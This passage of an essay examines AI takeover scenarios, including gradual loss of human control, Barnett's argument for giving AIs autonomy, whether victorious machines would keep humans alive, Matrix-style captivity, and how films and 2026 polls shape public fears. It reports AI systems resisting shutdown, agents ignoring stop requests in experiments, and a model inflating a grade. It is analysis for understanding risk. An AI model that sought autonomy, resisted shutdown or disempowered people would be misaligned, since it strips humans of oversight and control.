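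Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would change in the same way. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls companies, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that hold back on AI will become weaker than those that don't, leaving people with the least influence in the most powerful economies. This would be less of a problem if holding back weakened a country only slightly.

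Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that people could lose control permanently even while living in peace with machines. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest suddenly broke out.

### Power gained by lawful trade

Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence a catastrophe even if nobody breaks the law. Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, thinks it could be acceptable. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people lose most of their relative wealth, status and say in decisions but continue to live well alongside machines. He compares the peaceful kind to the decline of the landowning aristocracy, which dominated most societies until the Industrial Revolution and then lost its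 position within one or two centuries. Many aristocrats stayed rich, and some became richer by investing in industry.

Barnett argues that people let children grow up and become powerful, so they need a good reason to refuse the same freedom to a machine with an equally sophisticated mind. He does not think being made of silicon is a good reason. He also does not consider it peaceful for machines to steal people's wealth or heat the atmosphere until nobody can live in it.

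Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the essay, doubted the comparison with aristocrats, who lost ground because other people earned wages and grew rich. He expected machines' wages to fall to the cost of running them, like those of Hanson's ems, leaving machines nothing to save. If he is right, machines will not acquire much of the world's wealth through ordinary work unless the law or strong social norms help them.

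*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which the law does help the robots. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons and promise their earnings to charity. They soon do almost all the work and most of the consuming, and they outnumber human voters. No robot has attacked anyone. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose could lead to roughly this outcome if their limits on copying and political influence failed.

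In an online exchange, a reader asked Barnett about machines that buy farmland and use it for something else, leaving many people unable to provide for themselves. Suppose an acre of wheat makes 3,000 loaves a year. If machines are willing to pay $9,100 a year for the acre instead of $100, the land will stay in wheat only if each loaf costs $3 more. People with good dividends would hardly notice the increase, but anyone without an income would go hungry.

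Barnett replied that it would be bad if many people died destitute, whether humans or machines caused it. He thought this unlikely, because such a productive economy could easily support everyone through investments, welfare, charity and jobs where customers prefer a human. The reader doubted that people with no bargaining power would receive that support.

Famines partly support the reader's worry. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal did not have much less food than usual in 1943, but wartime inflation had made rice too expensive for rural labourers. Millions died, and many of the sales that priced them out were legal. A sale needs the agreement of the buyer and the seller, but not of the people it prices out. Barnett's argument is therefore a reasonable defence of relative disempowerment, as long as people keep a secure income. An absolute loss would not be excusable just because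 each trade was lawful, and his exceptions suggest that he would agree.

### What this means for the servant argument

The gradual account supports only the loss-of-control part of the fourth premise, but it does so even if the third premise is false and no machine pursues its own survival. In the grid example, the machine is obedient and the switch works, but the company cannot stop the machine without unacceptable losses. GideonF (2025) likewise argues in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that people could lose power permanently even if machines always let them press the switch.

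Training machines to accept shutdown would still be worthwhile, because it would remove one motive for a revolt. But it might also speed up the gradual loss of control, because people would have much less reason to hesitate before putting a machine in charge of a power grid or an army if it had never resisted being switched off.

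## Would the winners keep humans alive, as in The Matrix?

Machines that had taken power would still need a reason to keep people alive. In *The Matrix* the reason is energy. Morpheus, the rebel leader, says that the human body gives off over 25,000 BTUs of heat, which the machines combine with "a form of fusion" to get all the power they need. A BTU, or British thermal unit, is an amount of energy, so the figure means little without a period of time. WhatCulture's *The Matrix: 20 Things You Didn't Know* gives the output of a resting person as 356 BTUs an hour (about 100 watts), so reaching 25,000 would take nearly three days.

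### The battery calculation

All of those 100 watts come from food. Over a day they add up to 8.6 megajoules, or about 2,060 kilocalories, and a captive who ate less would slowly waste away. Ward, in *Science Behind the Fiction*, uses a lower figure of 1,350 kilocalories a day for an 84-kilogram person who never moves, but that person would also give off a third less heat.

The machines want electricity, and no engine can convert all of its heat into that. The largest share that even a perfect engine can recover is

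1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. A body at 37°C is at 310 kelvin and a room at 20°C is at 293 kelvin, so the limit is about 5.5 per cent, or 5.5 watts per person. Dedoimedo (2026), a technology blog, points out that a naked person at rest needs surroundings of about 27°C. That lowers the limit to 3.2 per cent and the output to about 3 watts. If the machines instead burned the food in a power station with an efficiency of 40 per cent, they would get 40 watts.

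Large numbers of captives don't help much. Dedoimedo calculates that 10 billion people would give off a terawatt of heat. At 5.5 per cent efficiency, that would yield 55 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as 55 typical nuclear reactors produce. The world had 430 reactors running in 2025. The machines would also have to draw on those 55 gigawatts to supply the food and run the pumps and the simulation.

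Growing food would take especially large amounts of energy in the film because people have blackened the sky, so crops would need lamps. Crops typically store about 1 per cent of the light as food, so growing 100 watts' worth of food would take about 10,000 watts of light, and the machines would get 5 watts back. Brotherton (2009), an astronomer and science fiction writer, objects that machines with enough fusion power to feed people would do better to use it directly. The machines also feed the dead to the living, but a human body contains roughly 125,000 kilocalories, enough to feed one captive for two months. A captive who lived for 70 years would therefore eat about 400 bodies and supply only one.

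In The A.V. Club's *The Wachowskis explain how Cloud Atlas unplugs people from the Matrix*, Lana Wachowski says that people provide the "continuous sparking" that a larger energy source needs, much as a battery starts a car. This deals with the physics, because a car battery can hold far less energy than the petrol. But it is hard to see why machines that can build fusion reactors would use people for this, since they would have to feed and entertain each person for 70 years.

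### Brains as processors

Many fans prefer a version in which the machines use human brains as computer processors. They often add that this was the original script, and that the studio changed it for fear of confusing audiences. Game Rant reports that the Wachowskis have said they planned a neural network made of people, but does not say when or where they said so, and it doubts that the studio was responsible for the change. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, treats the story as a persistent rumour.

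The best evidence for the story is "Goliath", which Neil Gaiman wrote for the film's website after reading the script, according to Dynamic Subspace's *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*. In Matrix Resolutions' summary, the narrator's world melts away when missiles kill 200,000 people whose brains form a central processing unit. Gaiman may have found this idea in the draft he read, or he may have invented it because the batteries bothered him, as they bothered other writers. August, a screenwriter, suggested processors to repair the plot but didn't claim that they had ever been in the script. Around the time of the film's release, someone guessed in a mailing-list post headed "Re: Matrix Shmatrix" that the batteries were a "dumbed-down" borrowing from Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, in which AIs secretly compute with human brains. A guess like that could easily have turned into a rumour about the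 studio.

Bill Pope, the film's cinematographer, described people as batteries in Probst (1999), *The Matrix: Welcome to the Machine*, so the crew understood the story that way by the time it reached cinemas. When The A.V. Club gave the Wachowskis a chance to blame the studio, they defended the batteries and did not mention processors. Neither interview shows what was in earlier drafts, but the people who repeat the claim don't quote a draft either, so it remains unproven.

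In theory, humans would make more sense as processors than as batteries. The brain uses about 20 watts and, by the estimates Restrepo cites, performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s performs about 10¹⁵ and uses around 700 watts. Even counting the 100 watts the whole body needs, the brain performs at least 70 times as many operations per watt as the chip.

However, nobody can load a new program into a brain as they would into a chip. Most of a brain's activity goes into being a particular person who sees, remembers and keeps their balance. Machines that could rewire neurons to do other work could probably also grow the tissue without a person attached, so they would not need a simulated world to keep anyone quiet.

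It would be easier to give human minds the kind of problem they already solve. The machines could disguise their own work as office jobs inside the simulation. Neo, the hero, is a programmer there and might be fixing the machines' code without knowing it. The captives would then be workers, and the machines would want to know whether the work justified the resources needed to keep them alive.

### What people could earn

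A machine that does everything better than people can still gain by trading with them. Economists call the reason comparative advantage. What matters is how much of one thing each side gives up to produce another:

| | Circuit designs per hour | Baskets of fruit per hour | Designs given up per basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose the machine gives a person 3 designs for picking 10 baskets. The machine could pick them itself in three minutes, but it can make 5 designs in that time, so it gains 2 by trading. The person gets 3 designs for an hour's work instead of the 1 they could have made alone.

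People who doubt that machines would bother with such deals sometimes remark that humans do not trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this is because people cannot communicate with ants, not because ants have nothing to offer. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning narrow pipes, if people could tell them what to do. Machines and people can talk to each other, so they would not have this problem.

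But people can benefit from a trade and still starve, because the cost of the machine limits their pay, as it limited the bookkeeper's. If machine time is worth $20 an hour, the three minutes of it saved by an hour of fruit picking are worth $1, so someone who picks for ten hours a day earns at most $10. If machine time falls to $2 an hour, the most they can earn is $1 a day.

In the past, starvation limited how far wages could fall, because when workers died, employers had to pay the survivors more. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that machines would remove this limit, since an employer short of workers could run more machines instead. Wages could then fall well below the cost of feeding a person. Epoch AI expects new technology to keep wages up for a while, but thinks progress must eventually slow while land and energy remain scarce. It puts the chance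 of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Competition for land could make this test demanding. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm that size might supply an average of 20 kilowatts, enough for two servers with eight powerful AI chips each. If land were scarce, a person would have to be worth more to the machines than those sixteen chips.

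The economist Noah Smith has argued, more hopefully, that something, such as the supply of chips, will always limit the number of AIs, so they will all be busy with their most valuable work and leave the rest to people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* disputes this. Smith's argument is strongest when machines are short of something people can do without, such as chips. If they were short of land or energy, they would be bidding for what people need to grow food.

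### The fate of working horses

Working horses had a comparative advantage too. Britain had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage became too low to cover its feed. Owners stopped breeding replacements and sent many horses to the slaughterhouse.

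*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses. People differ more from AIs than horses did from engines, so people and AIs can specialise. People can use new technology to become more productive, whereas horses could not drive tractors. People also own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. The essay accepts that none of this guarantees a wage high enough to live on.

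After a takeover, the third reason no longer applies, because the machines own themselves and everything else. The second depends on how fast tools for human workers improve compared with machines that need no worker. *Learning more from horse employment history* discusses a simple model in which human labour eventually becomes obsolete if the tools improve by 1 or 2 per cent a year and automation by 10 per cent or more. At 2 and 10 per cent, even a tenfold advantage for human workers would disappear in about 30 years.

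A conqueror would not need to pay its captives wages, but keeping them at work, like keeping a horse, would make sense only if their work was worth more than the food, land and guards they required. The machines in this scenario already do most of the world's work, so the captives' work probably would not be worth that much.

Britain still has horses because some people like them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people now keep them largely for entertainment, and in much smaller numbers.

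### The price of sparing people

People could die after a takeover without any machine wanting to kill them. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls this by far the most likely outcome. It predicts that a superhuman AI would use up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipe out humanity in the process.

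Waste heat from machine industry could by itself kill humans. Human civilisation uses about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machine industry doubled that use every year, within 13 years it would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The average surface temperature would then settle at around 70°C instead of 15°C, even without any extra greenhouse effect.

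The machines could avoid this by building more slowly or moving their industry into space. Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month. The delay would lose them less than a billionth of the resources they might eventually reach in space, so a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough. That wish might be left over from training, or it might come from expecting to meet aliens who would reward them for sparing people.

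Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance of at least that much motivation, and about a 20 per cent chance that such motivation would fail to save people. The machines might be too impatient to wait a month, or be racing one another, or never get round to such a tiny priority. This leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance that a slight wish exists and works. He then adds deaths from the takeover itself and from machines that actively want people dead. He expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI takes over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

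These figures depend heavily on the 85 per cent. One commenter put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would cut the 70 per cent to 12 per cent at most. The commenter reasoned that developers who could make a machine care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover too. A machine that had only partly learned to care might be satisfied with crude simulated humans who constantly praised it.

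That reply assumes that concern for people is very hard to produce, even in tiny amounts. Current models show some tendency toward it. In one experiment, they inflated a human employee's grade to save the person's job. Nobody knows whether this tendency would survive in a far more capable machine that had decided to seize power.

A billionth is also hard to interpret. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a billionth of it is about $100,000. People spend much more than that on pandas, but they also let obscure beetle species die out that would have cost less to save. Machines might treat humans more like the pandas or more like the beetles.

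*John Clark Levin's Shortform* objects that people would fight back rather than let industry kill them by accident. Levin therefore expects either fairly few deaths or complete extinction. If he is right, the machines' opinion of people matters less than whether people still threaten them. Survivors who kept rebelling would be a far bigger setback than a month's delay, and the machines would want a secure way to hold them.

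Early on, the machines might need people too. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because human workers keep the power stations and chip factories running. But this protection weakens as machines take over the work, and it is gone by the time the first premise of the argument is fully true.

### Zookeepers and enslaved gods

Even a machine that did not care about people at all might hesitate to destroy something it could not restore. Suppose it estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance that living humans would later prove useful, perhaps for research into how intelligence evolves, and that they would then be worth a hundred-thousandth of all its resources. The expected value of keeping them would be a hundred-millionth of its resources, ten times the billionth needed to keep them alive.

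By this argument, the machine has a stronger reason to preserve humanity than to keep most humans alive, because a few thousand people, or frozen embryos and a good library, might retain nearly everything it could want to know.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a similar outcome in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In his "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans for much the same reasons people keep pandas in zoos. The humans are safe and fed, but they feel like zoo animals and hate it. Tegmark points out that people design zoos to please visitors more than pandas, so an AI's zoo might not make the humans in it very happy.

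In Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce technology and wealth. The result depends on what its owners want and whether they can keep it confined. Tegmark considers giving the AI an enjoyable virtual world to live in while it does some work for people outside, which would reverse the roles in *The Matrix*. One drawback is that the AI might try to escape to get more computing power for its virtual world.

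In both scenarios the captor has a use for the captive. The enslaved god is valuable to its owners because it can do things they cannot. Humans in the zoo produce nothing the AI needs, so they are safe only as long as it finds them interesting.

Screen Rant reports a fan theory that the Matrix is a wildlife preserve meant to save humanity from extinction. Wheeler offers a political explanation. In the third film, machine society deletes any program without a purpose, and he suggests that the same law would have condemned the defeated humans. In his account, some machines wanted to spare them and others feared them, so calling them a power source gave every human a legal purpose and prevented a civil war among the machines. The theory is ingenious because it works even if the humans produce no net energy. It also assumes that some machines already wanted people to live.

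### Would captives need a simulation?

Morpheus says the purpose of the Matrix is control, but a machine that has won completely has simpler ways to control people. It could lock them up, sedate them, or let them live comfortably in a town they cannot leave. A false world would be unnecessary if they were content there, and perhaps even if they weren't, since they might be unable to do anything about it.

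Saving resources is a better reason for a simulation. Greenblatt suggests that machines with only a slight wish to keep people alive might ruin the Earth's surface and put the survivors in a shelter. Eight billion pods of two cubic metres each would fit into a cube about 2.5 kilometres wide, not counting the machinery. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers would take even less. Greenblatt thinks it might use only a trillionth of the machines' resources. People in pods or computers would need something to see and do, and simulating places would take less room than preserving real ones.

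The machines would not have to lie about the simulation. They could tell everyone that the Earth was uninhabitable and that this was the best home available. Lying makes sense if the truth would cause a revolt, or if people cannot be happy once they know it. In the film, Agent Smith, a program that polices the Matrix, says the machines first built a perfect world, but people would not accept it. That would be a reason to make the simulation less pleasant, but not to hide that it is a simulation. The rebel Cypher knows the truth and betrays his friends to get back in, though he also asks to forget everything.

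In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked. He argued that most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to actually do things, not just feel as if they had, and that pleasant experiences are therefore not all that matters to people. Felipe De Brigard later asked students to imagine that they were already plugged in and could leave. About half preferred to stay, and most did when told that their real life was in a prison. Part of the reluctance to plug in may be reluctance to give up a familiar life, and captives born in the Matrix would have no other life to miss.

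People in the Matrix would also keep more of real life than users of Nozick's experience machine, because they meet, marry and argue with other real people. David Chalmers argued in "The Matrix as Metaphysics", an essay for the film's website, that most of their everyday beliefs would be true. On his view, someone who believes there is a table in front of them is right, although the table is made of data. They are mistaken about what their world is ultimately made of, as people were before anyone knew about atoms.

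But they would also be mistaken about who holds power over them, so they could not object to how the machines treat them, bargain for something better or leave. Their elections could decide only what the machines allowed. If the machines ever lost interest in them, the captives would have no warning and no defence.

Humans kept alive this way could not fully trust their own contentment. In "Goliath", the machines rewind the narrator's life, alter his memories and send him on a one-way flight to destroy an alien ship. With under an hour of air left, he asks to spend it back in the dream world, and they agree. He feels grateful to them, and Matrix Resolutions suggests they may have designed him to feel that way. Bales's objection to building willing machine servants would also apply to him, since the machines gave him his desires because they had a use for someone with those desires.

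## What films and novels have led the public to expect

Far more people have seen *The Matrix* than have read Bostrom or Thornley, so films may have done more than arguments to shape what the public expects of machines. Fiction may supply the images people have of AI, change what they believe will happen, or change what they want governments to do. Each effect needs its own evidence, because someone can picture a killer robot whenever they hear about AI, think the film it came from is nonsense, and have no opinion about regulation.

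### The pictures in people's heads

There is good evidence that fiction supplies people's pictures of a future with AI. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students first imagined a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately described what they expected.

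Fifty of the 60 people interviewed brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. About a third used a film as shorthand for what they meant. One described her bad future as "Like the Matrix!" Another had never seen *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, but said the film had influenced him anyway.

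The students found good futures harder to describe. Many hoped that AI would cure diseases, but the details they gave were mostly about robots that wash the dishes and houses that respond to voice commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". Their sample is too small and narrow for the exact numbers to generalize well, but it shows that people can pick up a film's plot from jokes and conversation.

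*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of a larger and more varied sample, 1,222 people in the United States. Asked to describe AI in one word, 37 per cent mentioned robots or androids. Given a list of images, about 53 per cent associated AI with helpful robots and 43 per cent with killer robots. But only 29 per cent thought *The Matrix* portrayed AI realistically, while 51 per cent thought it did not.

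For a 2019 paper, "Scary Robots", Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented just over 1,000 people in Britain with eight common stories about AI. Half the stories were hopeful, such as AI making life easier, and half were frightening, such as AI taking control. Six of the eight aroused more concern than excitement. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites both this survey and a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of several well-known AI films. The same populations therefore know the films and feel uneasy about the stories. But the British respondents were reacting to the researchers' descriptions, so we cannot tell from their answers whether films caused the unease.

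### Do films change beliefs?

Asking people whether films influence them is the simplest way to find out, but the answers are not very informative. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, about 46 per cent said they got information about AI from entertainment and 47 per cent from the news, with many choosing both. Respondents can report where they remember hearing about AI, but they cannot know what they would have believed if they had never seen the films.

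People can also underestimate or overestimate how much science fiction has influenced them. Eight of the Budapest students said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up unprompted. Others may overestimate its influence because an interviewer's repeated questions about robot films make it seem important. When most students in a small survey name films as a major influence, they are mainly reporting what they believe influenced them.

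A better method is to compare the beliefs of people who rely on different sources. Nader and colleagues found that people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. About 19 per cent of the whole sample chose takeover from a list of things AI can do, while 51 per cent chose replacing human jobs.

Nader and colleagues found that 24 per cent of people who considered AI in entertainment realistic thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19 per cent of those who considered it unrealistic. They report this link as statistically significant, but on the counts alone (455 people in one group and 175 in the other) a gap of five points could easily be chance. Even if the link is real, the films may not have caused it, because someone who already expects a takeover will find *The Terminator* more realistic.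 The people who found the films realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, which is hard to explain if realistic-looking disasters simply frighten people.

Science fiction fans tend to favour AI. In March 2020 researchers from the University of Delaware surveyed a representative sample of 1,900 American adults. Among frequent viewers of science fiction, 67 per cent wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who did not watch it.

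The films need not have caused this difference either. Suppose 70 per cent of technology enthusiasts and 50 per cent of everyone else support developing AI, whatever they watch. If enthusiasts make up 85 per cent of frequent viewers and 25 per cent of non-viewers, support will be 67 per cent among frequent viewers and 55 per cent among non-viewers, the same as the Delaware figures.

The Budapest interviews suggest a more limited effect on beliefs. Only six students called science fiction completely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Most thought it exaggerated a real problem, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI. If these students are typical, a film about a robot uprising might persuade one viewer that people will become too dependent on machines and another that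 such fears are silly.

A convincing test, which none of these studies included, would assign people at random to watch either a film about a machine takeover or something unrelated, then ask about their expectations weeks later.

### Killer robots and public policy

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment on policy views and describe it on the politics site Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots". The campaigners' opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public.

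Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They used the phrase "killer robots" in only some versions of the questions, and asked half the sample about science fiction films before asking about the weapons. If the phrase or the reminder of the films frightened people, opposition to the weapons should have increased. Neither had a significant effect on opposition in the sample as a whole.

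In a survey by Young and Carpenter, people who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other respondents, and their opposition was stronger if they had just answered questions about the films. The researchers chose at random who got those questions first, so the reminder probably caused the increase. The gap between fans and everyone else is weaker evidence that the films influence opinion, since fans may differ in other ways. When opponents of the weapons explained their views in their own words, few gave science fiction as a reason. Most had moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

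Someone who loves technology could easily want more AI research and no AI weapons, so these fans may not actually disagree with the ones in Delaware's survey. Fiction may affect opinions about particular uses of AI without making people more hostile to AI in general. But the experiment tested only a phrase and a set of questions, so it cannot rule out that a lifetime of films had already made the whole population wary.

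### The polls of 2026

Fear that AI could destroy humanity is now common in the United States, but how many people express it depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about future threats to human survival. Public First, which polled 2,064 adults for Politico, asked how great a risk AI posed (reported in The Blaze's *Poll*, 2026). YouGov asked about technology in general.

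| Poll | What respondents said | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Public First, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| YouGov, 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |

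A person can be concerned about something they think will probably never happen, so the 73 per cent does not mean that three quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of public opinion research, also points out that AI is a varied and changing concept. One respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of Skynet.

These questions are not specifically about the Matrix scenario either, because AI could destroy humanity without seeking power, for example by helping a terrorist make a virus. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that more Americans worry about people using AI for harm than about AI acting on its own to harm people, though a majority worries about each. If films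 had determined what the public fears most, one would expect autonomous AI to rank first.

Many people also want slower development. In the Public First poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause to reduce the risks and 31 per cent preferred to continue. According to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent said in another poll in October that AI was developing too fast.

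News explains the timing of this concern better than films do. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that a researcher publicly left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of AI doing so within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent.

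*The Terminator* was 42 years old by then and *The Matrix* was 27, so the films alone cannot explain why concern is growing now. The September warnings are not the whole explanation either, because Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows concern increasing over several years of surveys. In 2025, according to Futurism, 67 per cent of Americans already thought that AI would have consequences beyond people's control.

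Fiction could still have made the warnings easier to believe. A scientist who says that machines might kill everyone does not have to explain the idea to an audience that has seen it on screen. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on a wider Politico poll, says that more than half of adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. All six countries had the same Hollywood films and much the same news, so comparing them does not separate the effect of fiction from that of the news.

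Using AI may also change opinions, but it does not consistently reassure people. In the Delaware survey, 63 per cent of people who used voice assistants such as Siri supported developing AI, compared with 51 per cent of non-users. In the later Budapest interviews, held after the release of ChatGPT, students relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Some thought that using a chatbot had shown that the films exaggerated. Others wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so well.

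*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025. Views of AI scientists and their work did not improve as more people began using AI. Working in technology does not seem to remove fear of it either. In YouGov's survey, 43 per cent of people who had worked in technology worried that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all Americans.

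### What the stories get wrong

Researchers complain most about the machines' motives. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris that nobody on his side of the debate expected computers to spontaneously want to harm people. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that AI risk did not look much like *The Terminator*, and mocked stories in which robots come to loathe humanity. Skluug, a pseudonymous writer on an online forum, quotes both remarks in an essay and thinks the critics have misremembered the film.

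In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks people because it decides they are all a threat, not because it hates them. In *Terminator 2*, it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, attacks the crew because it thinks that disconnecting it would endanger the mission. Both resemble, in violent form, the robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer fetch the coffee. *The Matrix* comes closer to showing machines that hate people, since Agent Smith calls human beings a plague, but even there the machines went to war after people had bombed them.

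The familiar stories are less accurate about bodies. The AI agents that ignored requests to stop in recent experiments were programs without bodies, working on code. A program can copy files, spend money or send instructions, although it needs people or machines to do physical work. Anyone who watches for walking robots may overlook an agent with access to a company's servers. *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, in Scientific American, quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on dangerous technologies, as saying that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it".

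Films show a long war mostly because the plot requires one. As skluug observes, people and machines in *The Terminator* are fairly evenly matched, and there would be no film if humans had no chance. A real war would last for years only if neither side gained a decisive advantage, which is hard to count on when one side can copy itself and is improving quickly. If people lose control gradually, there is no war. *WALL-E* (2008), in which machines do everything for people who have grown too idle to walk, is closer to that possibility, and one of the Budapest students gave it as her example of a bad future.

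Films also get some important things right. skluug reduces the case for concern to two claims: people may build machines more powerful than themselves, and those machines may not share their goals. *The Terminator* contains both. It also shows why people would give a machine so much power, since Skynet's makers trusted it to run the whole defence network. Skynet attacks when people try to switch it off, which is when Salib and Goldstein would also expect a fight.

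The film gets Skynet's motive roughly right, but that does not make the outcome likely. The film skips the step that Thorstad questions, from resisting shutdown to exterminating humanity. Skynet decides in a microsecond, so the audience never learns why none of its other goals stopped it.

### Should people who warn about AI mention the films?

Piper worried that listeners who imagine time-travelling robots with guns will laugh at the danger instead of thinking about it. Vicsek and Pinter similarly suggest that people may dismiss real problems because they resemble a film. Their students also tended to place disasters a century or two away, which would make those disasters easy to ignore.

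skluug thinks that avoiding the comparison is both dishonest and ineffective. *The Terminator* seems absurd partly because an AI tries to exterminate humanity, which is exactly what some researchers fear. If they say that the danger is nothing like the film and then describe machines killing everyone, listeners may suspect that the researchers are hiding something. It would be better, on this view, to admit that the idea sounds crazy and explain why it might be true anyway.

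As a precedent, skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. Ord said that after a comet struck Jupiter, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) made an impression on the public, and that this coincided with political support for looking for objects that might hit the Earth. The example is encouraging, but the comet may have mattered more than the films. The comparison is also limited because astronomers could find and count asteroids, while nobody can measure the goals of a future machine.

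In the experiment on autonomous weapons, calling them "killer robots" neither noticeably increased opposition nor caused a backlash. Both sides in this dispute may be overestimating how much a film reference matters, at least when people see it once in a survey. It may matter more to a politician who fears ridicule.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction. They think people avoid thinking about their deaths, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and cannot see how a distant catastrophe relates to their lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend focusing on nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They also argued in November 2025 that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public action. The following September, such warnings dominated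 the news and nearly half of Americans favoured a pause. That weakens their argument somewhat, although answering a poll is much easier than joining a campaign, and the interest may not last.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from other harms?

Another objection to talking about catastrophe is that it may make people less concerned about harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a defence of discussing the larger danger, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing problems. One said that vivid thought experiments make a risk easy to talk about but do not show that it is the greatest risk.

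Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. If warnings of catastrophe were a distraction, people who read them should have become less worried about the immediate harms.

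Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate should not treat the two as alternatives. The finding is also compatible with the advice from Trippenbach and colleagues, because talking about jobs may be the best way to get people's attention even if talking about extinction does not draw that attention away from jobs.

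The experiments are large and address the objection directly, but they measured people's concerns just after they had read a few headlines. Newspaper space and parliamentary time are more limited than a person's capacity to worry about several things, so warnings about catastrophe could still reduce coverage or funding for other problems without changing what individual readers care about. A frightening story could also help people who want action on bias or fraud by getting AI onto the agenda.

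The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the result but objects to how Hoes announced it online, where she called fears of catastrophe "sci-fi doom". The label illustrates Piper's worry because it makes the danger sound fictional in the same sentence that defends people's ability to think about it seriously.

### More hopeful stories

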